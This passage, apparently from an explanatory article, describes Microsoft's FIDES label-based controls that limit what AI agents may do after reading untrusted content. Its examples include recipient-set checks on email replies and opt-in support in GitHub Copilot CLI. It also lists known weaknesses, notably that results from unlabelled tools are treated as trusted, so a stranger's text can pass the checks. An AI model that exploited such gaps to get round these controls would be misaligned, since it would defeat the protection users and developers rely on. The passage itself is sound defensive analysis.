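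$$\{\text{Alex},\ \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex},\ \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}.$$

Marco isn't in the set, so the agent can't send him the reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the set would include him and the agent could send it.

The same post describes experimental support for these checks in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Users have to switch this support on, and it covers only selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server, which can optionally label its results. SC Media's claim is still fair if adoption means protection that ordinary users get by default, but it leaves out the quarantined model that developers can already use in Microsoft's toolkit.

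Writing policies for these systems still takes work. To connect another MCP server through Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to specify the format of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from the tool's arguments to its results, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests that an application could infer cautious labels from a tool's existing annotations, which would save work but cause more interruptions.

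Microsoft also lists several weaknesses in the Agent Framework version. One untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it, so an agent that reads email may soon be unable to use its more sensitive tools without approval. More dangerously, if a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats its results as trusted and public, so a stranger's text from that tool passes the checks as though the developer had written it. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.
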